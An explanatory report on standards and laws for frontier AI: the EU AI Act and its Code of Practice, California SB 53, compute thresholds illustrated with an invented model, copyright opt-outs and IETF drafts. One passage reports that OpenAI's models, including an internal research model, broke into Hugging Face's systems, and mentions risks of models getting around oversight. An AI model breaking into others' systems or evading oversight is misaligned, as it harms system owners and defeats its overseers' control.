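# International standards for frontier AI: training data, model testing and transparency

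## What a standard is and how it comes to bind a developer

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Standards for frontier AI are requirements and methods that governments, standards committees and companies have drafted for the developers of these models. They govern how a developer collects training data and tests the model, and what it tells the public and the authorities.

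In the narrow sense, a standard is a documented set of requirements or methods that a recognised body has agreed. Following it is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. People also use the word loosely for almost any rule about AI, including statutes and companies' own promises. A developer needs to know which kind it is dealing with, because the penalty for not complying ranges from none to a large fine.

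An invented developer, used here as an example, has yearly revenue of $2 billion. Its Model M has 400 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the developer trained it on 50 trillion tokens (short chunks of text) that came partly from 2 million web domains. We assume for now that Model M is large enough to fall under the laws of both the European Union and California.

Some of those 2 million domains belong to publishers who do not want AI companies to train on their articles. A publisher can say so in an opt-out, ideally a machine-readable one. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, regulates data collection by saying that the developer must have a copyright policy that includes finding and respecting these opt-outs, as the European Commission's *Article 53* sets out.

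A rule about testing would address what harm people could do with Model M. A tester might compare how far novices get in planning dangerous laboratory work with and without the model. Specialists call the difference uplift. NIST, the US government's measurement institute, has published draft practices for evaluating it, which are open for comment until February 22, 2027.

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces in full, requires the developer to publish a transparency report no later than the day it deploys Model M. In the report, the developer must state the intended uses, summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part.

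### Five kinds of text

Legislatures make laws, and breaking one brings a penalty. Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum is 0.05 percent of a year's revenue for Model M's developer, so a single fine would probably hurt it less than the publicity around the fine.

A code of practice turns a law's general duties into concrete steps, and companies choose whether to sign it. The most important one for frontier models is the EU's code of July 10, 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), independent experts wrote the code with many interested parties, and it has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI.

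A company that does not sign the code breaks no rule, but it must still show the Commission that it meets the AI Act by what the Act calls "alternative adequate means". xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove its compliance on transparency and copyright some other way. Signing gives no immunity either, since the text of the code, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, warns that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Companies invited to sign also faced the threat that, under Article 56 of the Act, the Commission could set common rules of its own if the experts did not finish in time or its AI Office found their code inadequate.

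A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has requested and then cited in the EU's Official Journal. Three recognised organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, may write such standards. For AI, the work falls mainly to JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. According to the European Commission, it brings together experts from industry, society and academia. A developer can ignore a harmonised standard without penalty, but it then loses the legal presumption of conformity and has to prove by other means that it meets the law.

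Voluntary international standards come mostly from ISO and IEC, two non-governmental organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, dates from 2017, and ISO lists the American National Standards Institute as its secretariat. Each country has one vote, according to slides by Diab, the committee's chair. A well-known example of a voluntary standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, which covers how an organisation manages its work with AI. A company can ignore the standard without consequence unless a customer, an insurer or a legislator has made following it a condition of something the company wants.

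A developer writes its own company policies, the most important of which is the safety framework, a published plan for identifying, testing for and limiting severe risks. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes two such documents: a Preparedness Framework, which sets out the company's approach to the most serious risks, and a Frontier Governance Framework, which applies parts of that approach to specific regulatory duties. Before California passed SB 53, a developer that broke such a policy usually risked little more than embarrassment. The legislators noted in the law that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily but that not all of the reporting was consistent or sufficient, so they required every large frontier developer to write, publish and comply with a framework. Model M's developer can now incur the same fine for breaking its own framework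 as for failing to publish one.

### The public bodies that test and advise

Some public bodies, such as NIST and its AI centre in the United States, supply much of the technical content without making law. The centre began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives the centre's newest name, which uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre helps industry develop voluntary standards and makes voluntary testing agreements with developers.

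The centre does this with few resources. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (ABC News, 2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing reports on the safety of particular AI systems. Two former government officials said staff there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre still issues guidance, including the draft on uplift.

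The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute, which has run joint evaluations with the American centre. Several other governments have also set up AI safety or security institutes. Two intergovernmental organisations, the OECD and the ITU, also appear often in this field, and both have formal liaison status with SC 42. The OECD, whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, publishes principles and policy guidance on AI. The ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, writes technical standards.

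### How a voluntary text gains force

The simplest way to make a voluntary text binding is to write it into law. SB 53 has a mechanism like this for incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as the state's own. A developer can then declare that it will follow the designated document instead of the state's rules. After that, meeting the document's requirements counts as compliance with the state's reporting rules, and failing to meet them violates state law. Voluntary federal guidance would thus become enforceable under California law, but only against developers that had chosen to follow it.

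The European Commission has a comparable power over codes of practice. It may approve a code through an implementing act and give it "general validity" within the EU, according to the copy of Article 56 on ai-act-law.eu. The article does not specify what that would mean for a company that never signed the code.

Presumption of conformity gives a standard legal effect while leaving it optional. The rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 40* covers both high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. If a provider follows a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal, the authorities must presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, to the extent that the standard covers them. An authority that disagrees has to prove that the provider falls short.

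Suppose a future harmonised standard on opt-outs required developers to read each website's robots.txt file, a plain text file in which the owner tells automated crawlers what they may fetch. Model M's developer follows the standard and keeps records for all 2 million domains. A regulator who suspects that the developer ignored opt-outs would then have to show that it did. If the developer had used its own method instead, it would have to show that the method was good enough. But the presumption applies only to what the standard covers. If the standard dealt only with robots.txt and a photographer had reserved her rights only in her site's terms of use, the developer could not rely on the presumption for her pictures.

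The European Commission's *Article 41* provides one other way to earn the presumption that comes with a harmonised standard. Under certain conditions, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself, and complying with them has the same legal effect. A code of practice does not have that effect, and neither does a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001. The Commission considers that the ISO/IEC standard's goals and definitions do not match the quality management that the AI Act requires, and has asked for a separate European standard.

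How much the missing presumption disadvantages a company that follows the code is debatable. The Commission calls codes and harmonised standards similar practical tools, and it has confirmed that the code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The Commission also assesses compliance, so a signatory that keeps its commitments has good reason to feel safe. But that assurance depends on the Commission's judgement rather than on a legal rule, as a presumption would. It may also be temporary, because Article 53 allows providers to rely on codes only until a harmonised standard appears.

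Customers can impose a standard with no law behind it at all. Microsoft's *Supplier Security & Privacy Assurance (SSPA) Program Guide* (2025) shows how this works. Suppliers whose services involve AI must provide independent assurance that they meet Microsoft's requirements, and most can choose among several ways of doing so. Where the service involves a "Sensitive Use" of AI, such as credit scoring or medical diagnosis, the guide makes ISO/IEC 42001 certification compulsory. Microsoft's purchasing software checks each supplier's status and blocks new work for any supplier marked red. For a small firm that lives on such contracts, this is a harder sanction than many fines. (Microsoft issued a new edition of the guide in March 2026.)

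Government purchasing can also push developers to follow a standard. In March 2026 the US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys on behalf of federal agencies, announced that it would work with NIST's centre on clearer and more consistent ways to test AI before agencies use it. The GSA presented this as help for agencies and set no conditions for sellers. But a developer that wants to sell to a large buyer has a strong reason to run the test that buyer prefers.

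Insurers can similarly push developers to follow a standard. An insurer can ask for evidence that a developer follows a recognised standard before covering it against claims, and can charge more or exclude certain losses if the developer has none. The pressure depends on how much the developer wants cover, and neither SB 53 nor Article 53 requires a developer to buy insurance.

Courts can also give a standard legal weight. In a negligence case, the question is usually whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a judge or jury may consider what recognised standards recommended at the time. A developer that skipped a widely used test would have to explain why. Having run the test would help a developer's case but would seldom be a complete defence, since a court can find that the whole industry was careless. SB 53 leaves this route open by providing that its new duties do not limit anyone's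 rights or remedies under existing law. The legislators also wrote that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks.

The remaining route is a law that requires developers to explain their approach to standards. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe, in its published framework, how it approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices", but does not require it to follow any particular standard. New York's RAISE Act has almost the same wording but requires the description to be "in detail", according to the amendment text from the New York State Senate. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

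This becomes enforceable once the developer has written something specific. Suppose Model M's developer states in its framework that it will follow NIST's practices for measuring uplift before each release. NIST's document is voluntary, but SB 53 obliges the developer to comply with its own framework. If the developer then releases a new version without running the tests, the Attorney General can seek a penalty for breaking the framework. If the developer claims to have run them, it may have committed a second violation, because the law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance.

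The weak point is that the developer chooses what to promise. It can describe its approach to standards so generally that nobody could show that it had broken a promise. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Vague promises therefore carry less legal risk than precise ones, which gives developers a reason to be vague under a law meant to make them transparent.

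### Where the rules for frontier models sit

Most of these routes work only if a suitable standard exists, and few exist for frontier models. The formal standards that are furthest along deal with organisations and high-risk applications. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI work. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC lists ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, all for high-risk AI systems, meaning systems whose use could seriously harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights.

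*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), confirms that the request leaves out the duties on general-purpose models. It also found that international standards tended to protect the objectives of the organisation using AI, whereas the Act addresses risks to individuals, and that existing standards did not cover many generative systems. The gap in Europe has not closed since. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, one harmonised standard had appeared, on quality management, and the Commission had yet to request any for general-purpose models.

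So the developer of Model M cannot obtain a presumption of conformity for its opt-out policy or its risk tests. A firm that builds a medical diagnosis tool on Model M may one day have a full set of harmonised standards to follow, but Model M's developer has the Code of Practice instead. The other rules aimed directly at frontier models are also outside standards, in laws such as SB 53 and the RAISE Act and in the companies' own frameworks.

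California and New York require developers to explain how they incorporate national and international standards, but hardly any of those standards address frontier models. Developers' explanations therefore have to rely mostly on "industry-consensus best practices", which the industry has a large say in defining. OpenAI, for instance, helped to found the Appia Foundation, which plans to turn international standards and existing frameworks into practical criteria that outside assessors can check. If the plan works, assessors will be able to measure companies against something more definite than each company's own description, but OpenAI will be measured against criteria written by a body it helped to found.

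## Working out which rules apply to a model

Whether the strictest EU and Californian rules apply to Model M depends first on its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. SB 53's threshold for a "frontier model" is ten times higher, at 10^26 FLOP. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026) reports that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

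The EU also has a much lower compute threshold. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count, however much compute it used. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy, and providers of models above the 10^25 threshold must also assess and limit severe risks. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

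### Estimating training compute

Nobody counts the operations one by one. For most language models, developers use an approximation:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens the model processes in training. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token. In the forward pass, the model predicts the next token, using each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. In the backward pass, the software works out how to reduce the error in that prediction. It uses about two operations per parameter to pass the error back through the model's layers and two more to work out how the parameter should change.

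*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study by outside experts for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, uses the same split. It gives 2 × N × D as the number of operations needed to run a model without training it. Each parameter that a developer freezes during training takes four operations per token instead of six, because the software does not need to work out how to change it.

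Model M's training compute is 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (5 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above both the EU and California thresholds. If the developer also trained a second model with the same 400 billion parameters on only 15 trillion tokens, that model would use 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU would presume that it poses systemic risk, but it would not be a frontier model in California. Repeated data counts each time the model trains on it. In one example in the guidelines, a model goes through 61 billion tokens 164 times, which the Commission counts as about 10 trillion tokens.

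A developer can check the result against its hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the training time in seconds, each chip's peak speed and the share of that speed achieved (utilisation). If Model M's developer ran 50,000 chips for 69 days, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP per second and 40 percent utilisation, it would again get about 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The two methods often give different figures. Across 23 comparisons, Erben and colleagues found that they differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average, and recommended that providers report both figures. The Commission lets providers choose one method and accepts an error of up to 30 percent, so the true figure for Model M could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.56 × 10^26. This makes no difference in the EU, but the low end is below California's threshold, so the developer would want a better estimate before telling California that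 the law did not apply.

### What goes into the count

Developers now do a good deal of work on a model after the main training run, and the Commission's general rule is that they should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The rule should therefore cover both the compute used to update the parameters and the compute the model uses on its attempts. Developers can leave out compute used for training a separate "reward model" to score those attempts, for safety tests, and for failed experiments.

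SB 53 likewise counts the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, used the same threshold of 10^26 operations but did not specify whether fine-tuning counted.

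The compute used to generate synthetic data (training data produced by a model) counts toward the EU's training compute threshold unless the data is publicly accessible. Discarded data counts too, so if a model generates 100 samples and the developer keeps the best 10, the compute for all 100 is included. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public data. On a literal reading, a developer just over the threshold could get below it by publishing its synthetic data. Erben and colleagues would have excluded reusable synthetic data, though they acknowledged that the Act's recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities to count.

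A mixture-of-experts model passes each token through only a few of its subnetworks, so many of its parameters are inactive at any moment. The Commission offers the 6ND formula for dense models, which use every parameter for every token, and its broader method is to count the operations performed in training. Erben and colleagues conclude from this that N should include only the active parameters. If Model M used just 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, its total would fall to 1.2 × 10^25 operations. That is far below California's threshold and so close to the EU's that the 30 percent margin could decide whether the model exceeds it.

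When another firm fine-tunes Model M, the Commission treats that firm as the provider of a new model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Model M, a third is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, and the Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach that level. If the firm does not know Model M's training compute and cannot estimate it, the limit is instead a third of the 10^25 threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24. A firm that knows the figure can therefore use twelve times as much compute for fine-tuning before it becomes a provider.

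Which rules apply could also depend on the kind of arithmetic used to train the model. The AI Act mentions only floating-point operations, whereas SB 53 covers "integer or floating-point operations". In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) advised the EU to say just "operations", which would prevent arguments over models trained partly with integers.

### Contesting the result

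Model M's developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model's training compute will pass 10^25 floating-point operations. Developers book computing capacity well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The obvious way is to show that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The developer must supply the evidence, such as actual or forecast scores on standard tests. It cannot rely on safeguards, because the Commission considers that a capable model with protections still poses the risk. The extra duties apply while the Commission decides. If the Commission accepts the argument, the duties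 end, but the developer must notify it again if the facts change substantially.

The definition compares a model with the best models of the time, so a model becomes easier to exempt as others overtake it. The sibling would have a decent case for exemption if newer models clearly outperformed it. Model M's case would be harder, because the Commission also considers how far a model exceeds the threshold.

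The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Impact can depend on more than a model's capabilities. Another study for the Joint Research Centre proposed "reach", the number of people using a model, as a sign of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*.

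### Revenue and release

California adds a test of the company's size. A developer of a frontier model becomes a "large frontier developer", subject to most of the law's duties, if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Model M's developer qualifies, with $2 billion. A start-up with little revenue that trained an identical model would be a frontier developer with fewer duties. A company with $2 billion in revenue that had trained only the sibling model would not be a frontier developer at all.

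The revenue figure was a political compromise. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at $100 million, and a California Assembly committee's analysis lists the increase among the changes legislators made to address opposition. Revenue is easy to check and spares small firms, but is a poor guide to danger, since the start-up's model could do the same harm. A third option is the cost of training. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed, which set a threshold of $100 million in training costs.

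Release matters more in the EU than in California. SB 53 applies to anyone who has "trained, or initiated the training of" a frontier model (quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025), so a company can become a frontier developer before it has a finished model. The AI Act's duties apply to a provider that places a model on the EU market, which includes offering it through a download, an app or a paid online interface. If the developer supplies Model M to a firm outside the EU and that firm sells in the EU a product built on the model, the developer is still the provider unless it clearly ruled out such use.

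A model that its developer uses only internally may also count as placed on the market. The Commission's examples include internal use that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. If Model M's developer used it to run part of a public chatbot service, the model would probably be in scope. If the developer used it only for its researchers' experiments, the developer could cite the Act's exclusion for research and development before a model reaches the market.

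This question became pressing in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the breach. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warned companies not to assume that the Act exempts in-house models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal deployments only "in some cases", for risks that arise when models get around oversight.

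### Is compute a good trigger?

Compute is a stand-in for what a model can do, and critics argue that the connection is weakening. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations today can match one that was above that level a few years ago. A small amount of extra training can also improve a model's abilities greatly. Erben and colleagues cite a small model whose score on a mathematics test rose from 45 to 68 percent after further training that used about 2 percent as much compute as the original training.

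Distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs, makes the problem worse. If another company used Model M to generate 5 trillion tokens, kept them private and trained a 40-billion-parameter model on them, the training would take 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP and generating the tokens would take 4 × 10^24. The total, 5.2 × 10^24, is about half the EU threshold. The 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP that went into Model M would not count towards it, although much of the small model's ability would come from Model M. If Model M's own developer did this, the Commission might well regard the small model as a version of Model M, because it treats a provider's later work on a model as part of that model's lifecycle.

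Training compute also leaves out the computation a model uses when it runs. A model can often solve harder problems if it reasons for longer or makes many attempts. As an illustration, *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) describes a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answers in one go, but perhaps only 10^24 if the model can use more computation when it runs. None of the thresholds Ansari reviewed covers this additional computation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes a similar point about rules that focus on the initial training run, since reinforcement learning and computation during use have both become more important.

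Defenders mostly accept these facts but argue that the alternatives are worse. A developer can estimate a model's compute before training starts, when there is no model yet for a regulator to test. More compute also costs more, so a threshold mostly applies to companies that can afford to comply. And outsiders could check the figure against a cloud provider's records without seeing the model. This check is largely theoretical so far. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), found that regulators still rely on figures that developers report themselves.

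The better defence is that compute should serve only as a first filter, a use that Ansari also supports. This works reasonably well in the EU, where a developer can contest a false alarm and the Commission can designate a dangerous model that the filter missed. It works less well in California, where legislators removed a power for the Attorney General to adjust which developers the law covers and replaced it with a yearly report from the state's Department of Technology. If a very capable model is trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, below the state's threshold, the department can recommend a change, but the legislature has to make it.

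### Attempts to move the threshold

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold by a delegated act, without renegotiating the AI Act. France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision.

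Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26, because the existing one would capture too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. They wanted the rule to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, few enough for a regulator to examine properly. But raising the threshold makes sense only for that purpose. If the aim is to catch every model above a certain level of ability, the threshold should fall over time as efficiency improves.

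*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reports that an internal Commission note in February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities. The note postponed work on the criteria for systemic risk, so classification depends more on compute. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that by April the Commission still had not committed to a new figure, although observers expected tens of models to pass the existing one within months. Enforcement began in August, and in September Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force. If the Commission raised it to 10^26, Model M would still exceed the threshold, but its sibling would avoid the extra duties unless the Commission designated it.

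## Collecting training data: permission, opt-outs and quality checks

Model M's developer needs a copyright policy in the EU regardless of whether the Commission changes its compute threshold. The policy matters from the first day the developer's crawlers fetch pages from the 2 million domains, because the developer can delete a forbidden page before training but has no reliable way to remove it from the model afterwards.

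### Permission under the Code of Practice

The copyright chapter of the EU's Code of Practice has five measures. Under the first, signatories write their copyright policy in a single document, keep it up to date and decide who in the company is responsible for it. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish a summary.

Under the second measure, on lawful access, signatories promise not to bypass paywalls or other technical barriers. They also promise to keep their crawlers off websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area have recognised as persistent copyright infringers on a commercial scale. Culture Action Europe, a network of cultural organisations, objected to the commercial-scale condition, "as if the non-commercial character makes piracy acceptable". The measure also doesn't require signatories to exclude a new pirate site until a court or public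 authority has recognised it as such an infringer.

Under the third measure, on opt-outs, signatories must use crawlers that follow robots.txt. They must also respect other machine-readable opt-out formats that a European or international standards body has adopted, or that are both widely used by rights holders and generally agreed on in EU-level talks. They must publish information about their crawlers and give rights holders a way to receive automatic notice of changes.

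The last two measures apply after collection. Signatories take technical steps to stop the model from reproducing protected training material, and forbid infringing uses in their terms. They also name a contact for rights holders and handle complaints within a reasonable time. They may set aside complaints that are plainly unfounded or repeat an earlier one by the same person. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, the Code came out two months late partly because it was hard to make both AI developers and the creative industries comfortable with this chapter.

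The promises about access and opt-outs apply only when a signatory crawls the web itself or has someone do it on its behalf. If Model M's developer downloaded a web archive that another organisation had compiled for its own purposes, the Code would not oblige it to check that archive for opt-outs. Copyright law would still apply, and the chapter warns that following the Code does not amount to complying with that law, so a signatory that kept every promise could still lose a copyright lawsuit.

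### Why the law differs between countries

The countries with the most AI business balance the interests of rights holders and technology companies differently. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis of large collections) unless the rights holder has opted out. To encourage data industries, Japan's Copyright Act has since 2019 allowed copying for data analysis unless it would unreasonably harm the rights holder, and it provides no opt-out. The United States has no special rule, so courts apply the general doctrine of fair use case by case. In June 2025, a federal judge held that Anthropic's training on books was fair use but that its building of a library from pirated copies was not. British legislation allows data mining without permission only for non-commercial research. In December 2024 the government proposed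 a commercial exception with an opt-out, which artists and publishers opposed. A recital of the EU's AI Act extends the copyright policy to every provider that sells in the EU, wherever it trained the model, so in the view of the EU's legislators, Model M's developer could not avoid the EU's rules by training in Japan. The recital's reach is disputed, because recitals are not binding and copyright law normally applies only within the territory that enacted it.

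### What a robots.txt file can express

Martijn Koster devised robots.txt in 1994. The formal version, Koster's *Robots Exclusion Protocol* (2022), is a standard of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical rules. A newspaper's file might look like this:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /subscribers/

User-agent: ExampleTrainingBot
Disallow: /
```

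The first group of lines applies to every crawler that the file does not name. These crawlers may fetch anything except the subscribers' pages, because the rule with the longest matching path applies. The second group bars ExampleTrainingBot from the whole site.

All of these lines control only fetching. The newspaper cannot write "index this but do not train on it", because the format has no way to specify what a crawler's owner may do with a page afterwards. Publishers usually work around this by blocking crawlers by name. OpenAI, for example, collects training data with a crawler called GPTBot and runs a separate one, OAI-SearchBot, for search, so a publisher can block the first and admit the second. This depends on companies using separate crawlers for each purpose and on publishers knowing all the names. A new training crawler that the newspaper has not named falls under its first group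 and may fetch nearly everything.

The file does not block access, either. Koster's standard states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization", and that listing a directory in the file makes its location public. The website's operator also controls the robots.txt file, but may not own the copyright in the works on the site. A photographer whose pictures appear in an online magazine has no control over the magazine's file. If somebody copies her pictures to another site, crawlers will follow that site's file instead.

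### The IETF's AI Preferences drafts

In January 2025 the IETF set up a working group, AI Preferences, to give publishers a standard way to state such wishes. It has two drafts. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, describe how to attach a statement to a web page. The newspaper could add one line to its first group:

```
User-agent: *
Allow: /
Disallow: /subscribers/
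Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
```

A crawler's owner could then fetch the articles and list them in a search engine, but the newspaper would have asked the owner not to train generative AI on them. The newspaper could also send the statement in the header sent with each page, which would let it make different requests for different pages.

The labels come from the other draft, Keller and Thomson's *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (2026). The version of September 2026 has three:

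| Label | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| train-ai | Using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model | Training models that do only non-generative work |
| ai-use | Giving content to a generative model as input | Content the user provides directly, and training |
| search | Selecting content and sending users to it, with links and relevant excerpts | Summaries |

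The second label is for chatbots that look up articles while answering a question. A publisher can set each label to "y" or "n". If it sets neither, its preference is unknown, and Keller and Thomson leave the crawler's owner to decide what to do. If two statements about the same content conflict, the more restrictive one applies.

The search label overrides the other two, so even with the line above, a search company could train a model on the newspaper's articles as long as it used the model only for search of the permitted kind. The labels must be in lower case, so a publisher that typed "Train-AI=n" would have expressed no preference. A statement also doesn't apply retroactively. If the newspaper added its line a week after Model M's crawler had visited, the line would affect the articles only once the crawler had fetched both the new file and the articles again.

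The drafts looked nearly finished in the summer of 2025. After a two-day meeting that July, Open Future's *IEFT AI preferences working group* (2025) reported that the chairs saw a reasonable level of consensus on the vocabulary. Paul Keller, one of the vocabulary's editors, works for Open Future. In September the chairs made a last call, the step at which members confirm that a text is ready, but it failed. The chairs' slides for the next meeting, the IETF's *AI Preferences* (2025), attributed the failure to strong disagreements that had not been apparent earlier, and noted that many new participants had joined.

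The IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025) describes a fundamental objection to the project, which was that AI is a technique and not a purpose. Search engines use AI at almost every stage, so a publisher that forbade "AI" might unintentionally disappear from search results. Stating a preference about AI in general would be like stating one about the Python programming language. The group accepted this objection and rewrote the categories around what people do with the content. It then had to agree on which purposes should have a label and where each one ended, which has proved harder.

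Some working group members wanted a catch-all label. At a meeting recorded in the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025), one argued that a publisher could then refuse everything and permit only the uses it understood. Keller wanted a category roughly equal to text and data mining in EU law, to help European rights holders. Opponents feared unintended consequences. The September draft has no such label, so a European publisher cannot reserve all its data mining rights with this vocabulary alone. It can refuse generative training and generative use, but it has no label for refusing other uses, for example the training of an image classifier.

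The definition of training has shifted between broad and narrow. According to the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), some members worried that a broad definition would cover spam filters and tools that detect child abuse images. Others saw a loophole in a narrow one, since a company could train a model for a non-generative purpose and later use it to generate text. When polled, the people in the room strongly favoured the broad definition. The September draft nevertheless covers only generative models.

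The label for AI use divides the group most clearly along commercial lines. At the April meeting, the label's supporters said that AI answers were replacing search traffic, so small publishers were losing visitors, and that chatbots were damaging publishers' reputations with "Frankenstein recipes" and wrong itineraries. A sceptic answered that trying to control information after publishing it breaks the basic bargain of the open web. The label was missing from Keller and Thomson's August 2026 draft but returned in the September draft. Members have yet to decide whether a user who pastes a link into a chatbot has "directly" provided the linked article.

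The group's deadline for both drafts slipped from August 2025 to August 2026, according to the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, and that date has also passed. The September vocabulary is marked as not reflecting consensus, and in November a chair asked on the group's IETF mailing list about another meeting in February 2027. In 2025, the chairs thought agreement on the training label was within reach and asked whether the group could release it alone. Releasing it then would have been useful to people who mainly object to training.

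A finished standard would not oblige anyone to obey it. Keller and Thomson state that whether to follow a preference is outside their draft's scope. The obligation could come from the Code of Practice, whose signatories promise to follow robots.txt and any later version that the IETF shows to be workable for both AI companies and rights holders. Illyes and Thomson's draft would formally update the robots.txt standard. If the IETF approves it, rights holders could argue that OpenAI, Google and the other companies that accepted the copyright chapter have already promised to honour the new line, though the companies could reply that nobody has shown it to be workable yet.

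### Quality in the ISO and European texts

A page can be poor training material even if a developer has permission to use it. The main international standard on data quality for analytics and machine learning is the ISO/IEC 5259 series. ISO and IEC published the first four parts in 2024, covering terms, measures, management and day-to-day processes such as labelling, and a fifth part, on governance, in 2025.

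The series applies to any organisation that uses data for analytics or machine learning. An organisation following it decides which qualities its data needs, chooses measures for them, sets targets, and checks the data throughout its life. The qualities include accuracy, completeness, balance, relevance and representativeness. Many measures are simple ratios. If a bank has 10,000 past loan applications and 300 lack the applicant's income, that field is 97 percent complete. The series does not set a pass mark, so the bank must decide whether 97 percent is enough.

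JTC 21, the European committee on AI standards, is writing prEN 18284, a draft standard on the quality and governance of datasets that is meant to turn Article 10 of the AI Act into procedures. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk AI systems to keep track of where their data came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, what they assumed it measured, and which gaps and biases they found. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. Because the standard is still a draft, following it does not yet give providers a presumption of conformity with the Act.

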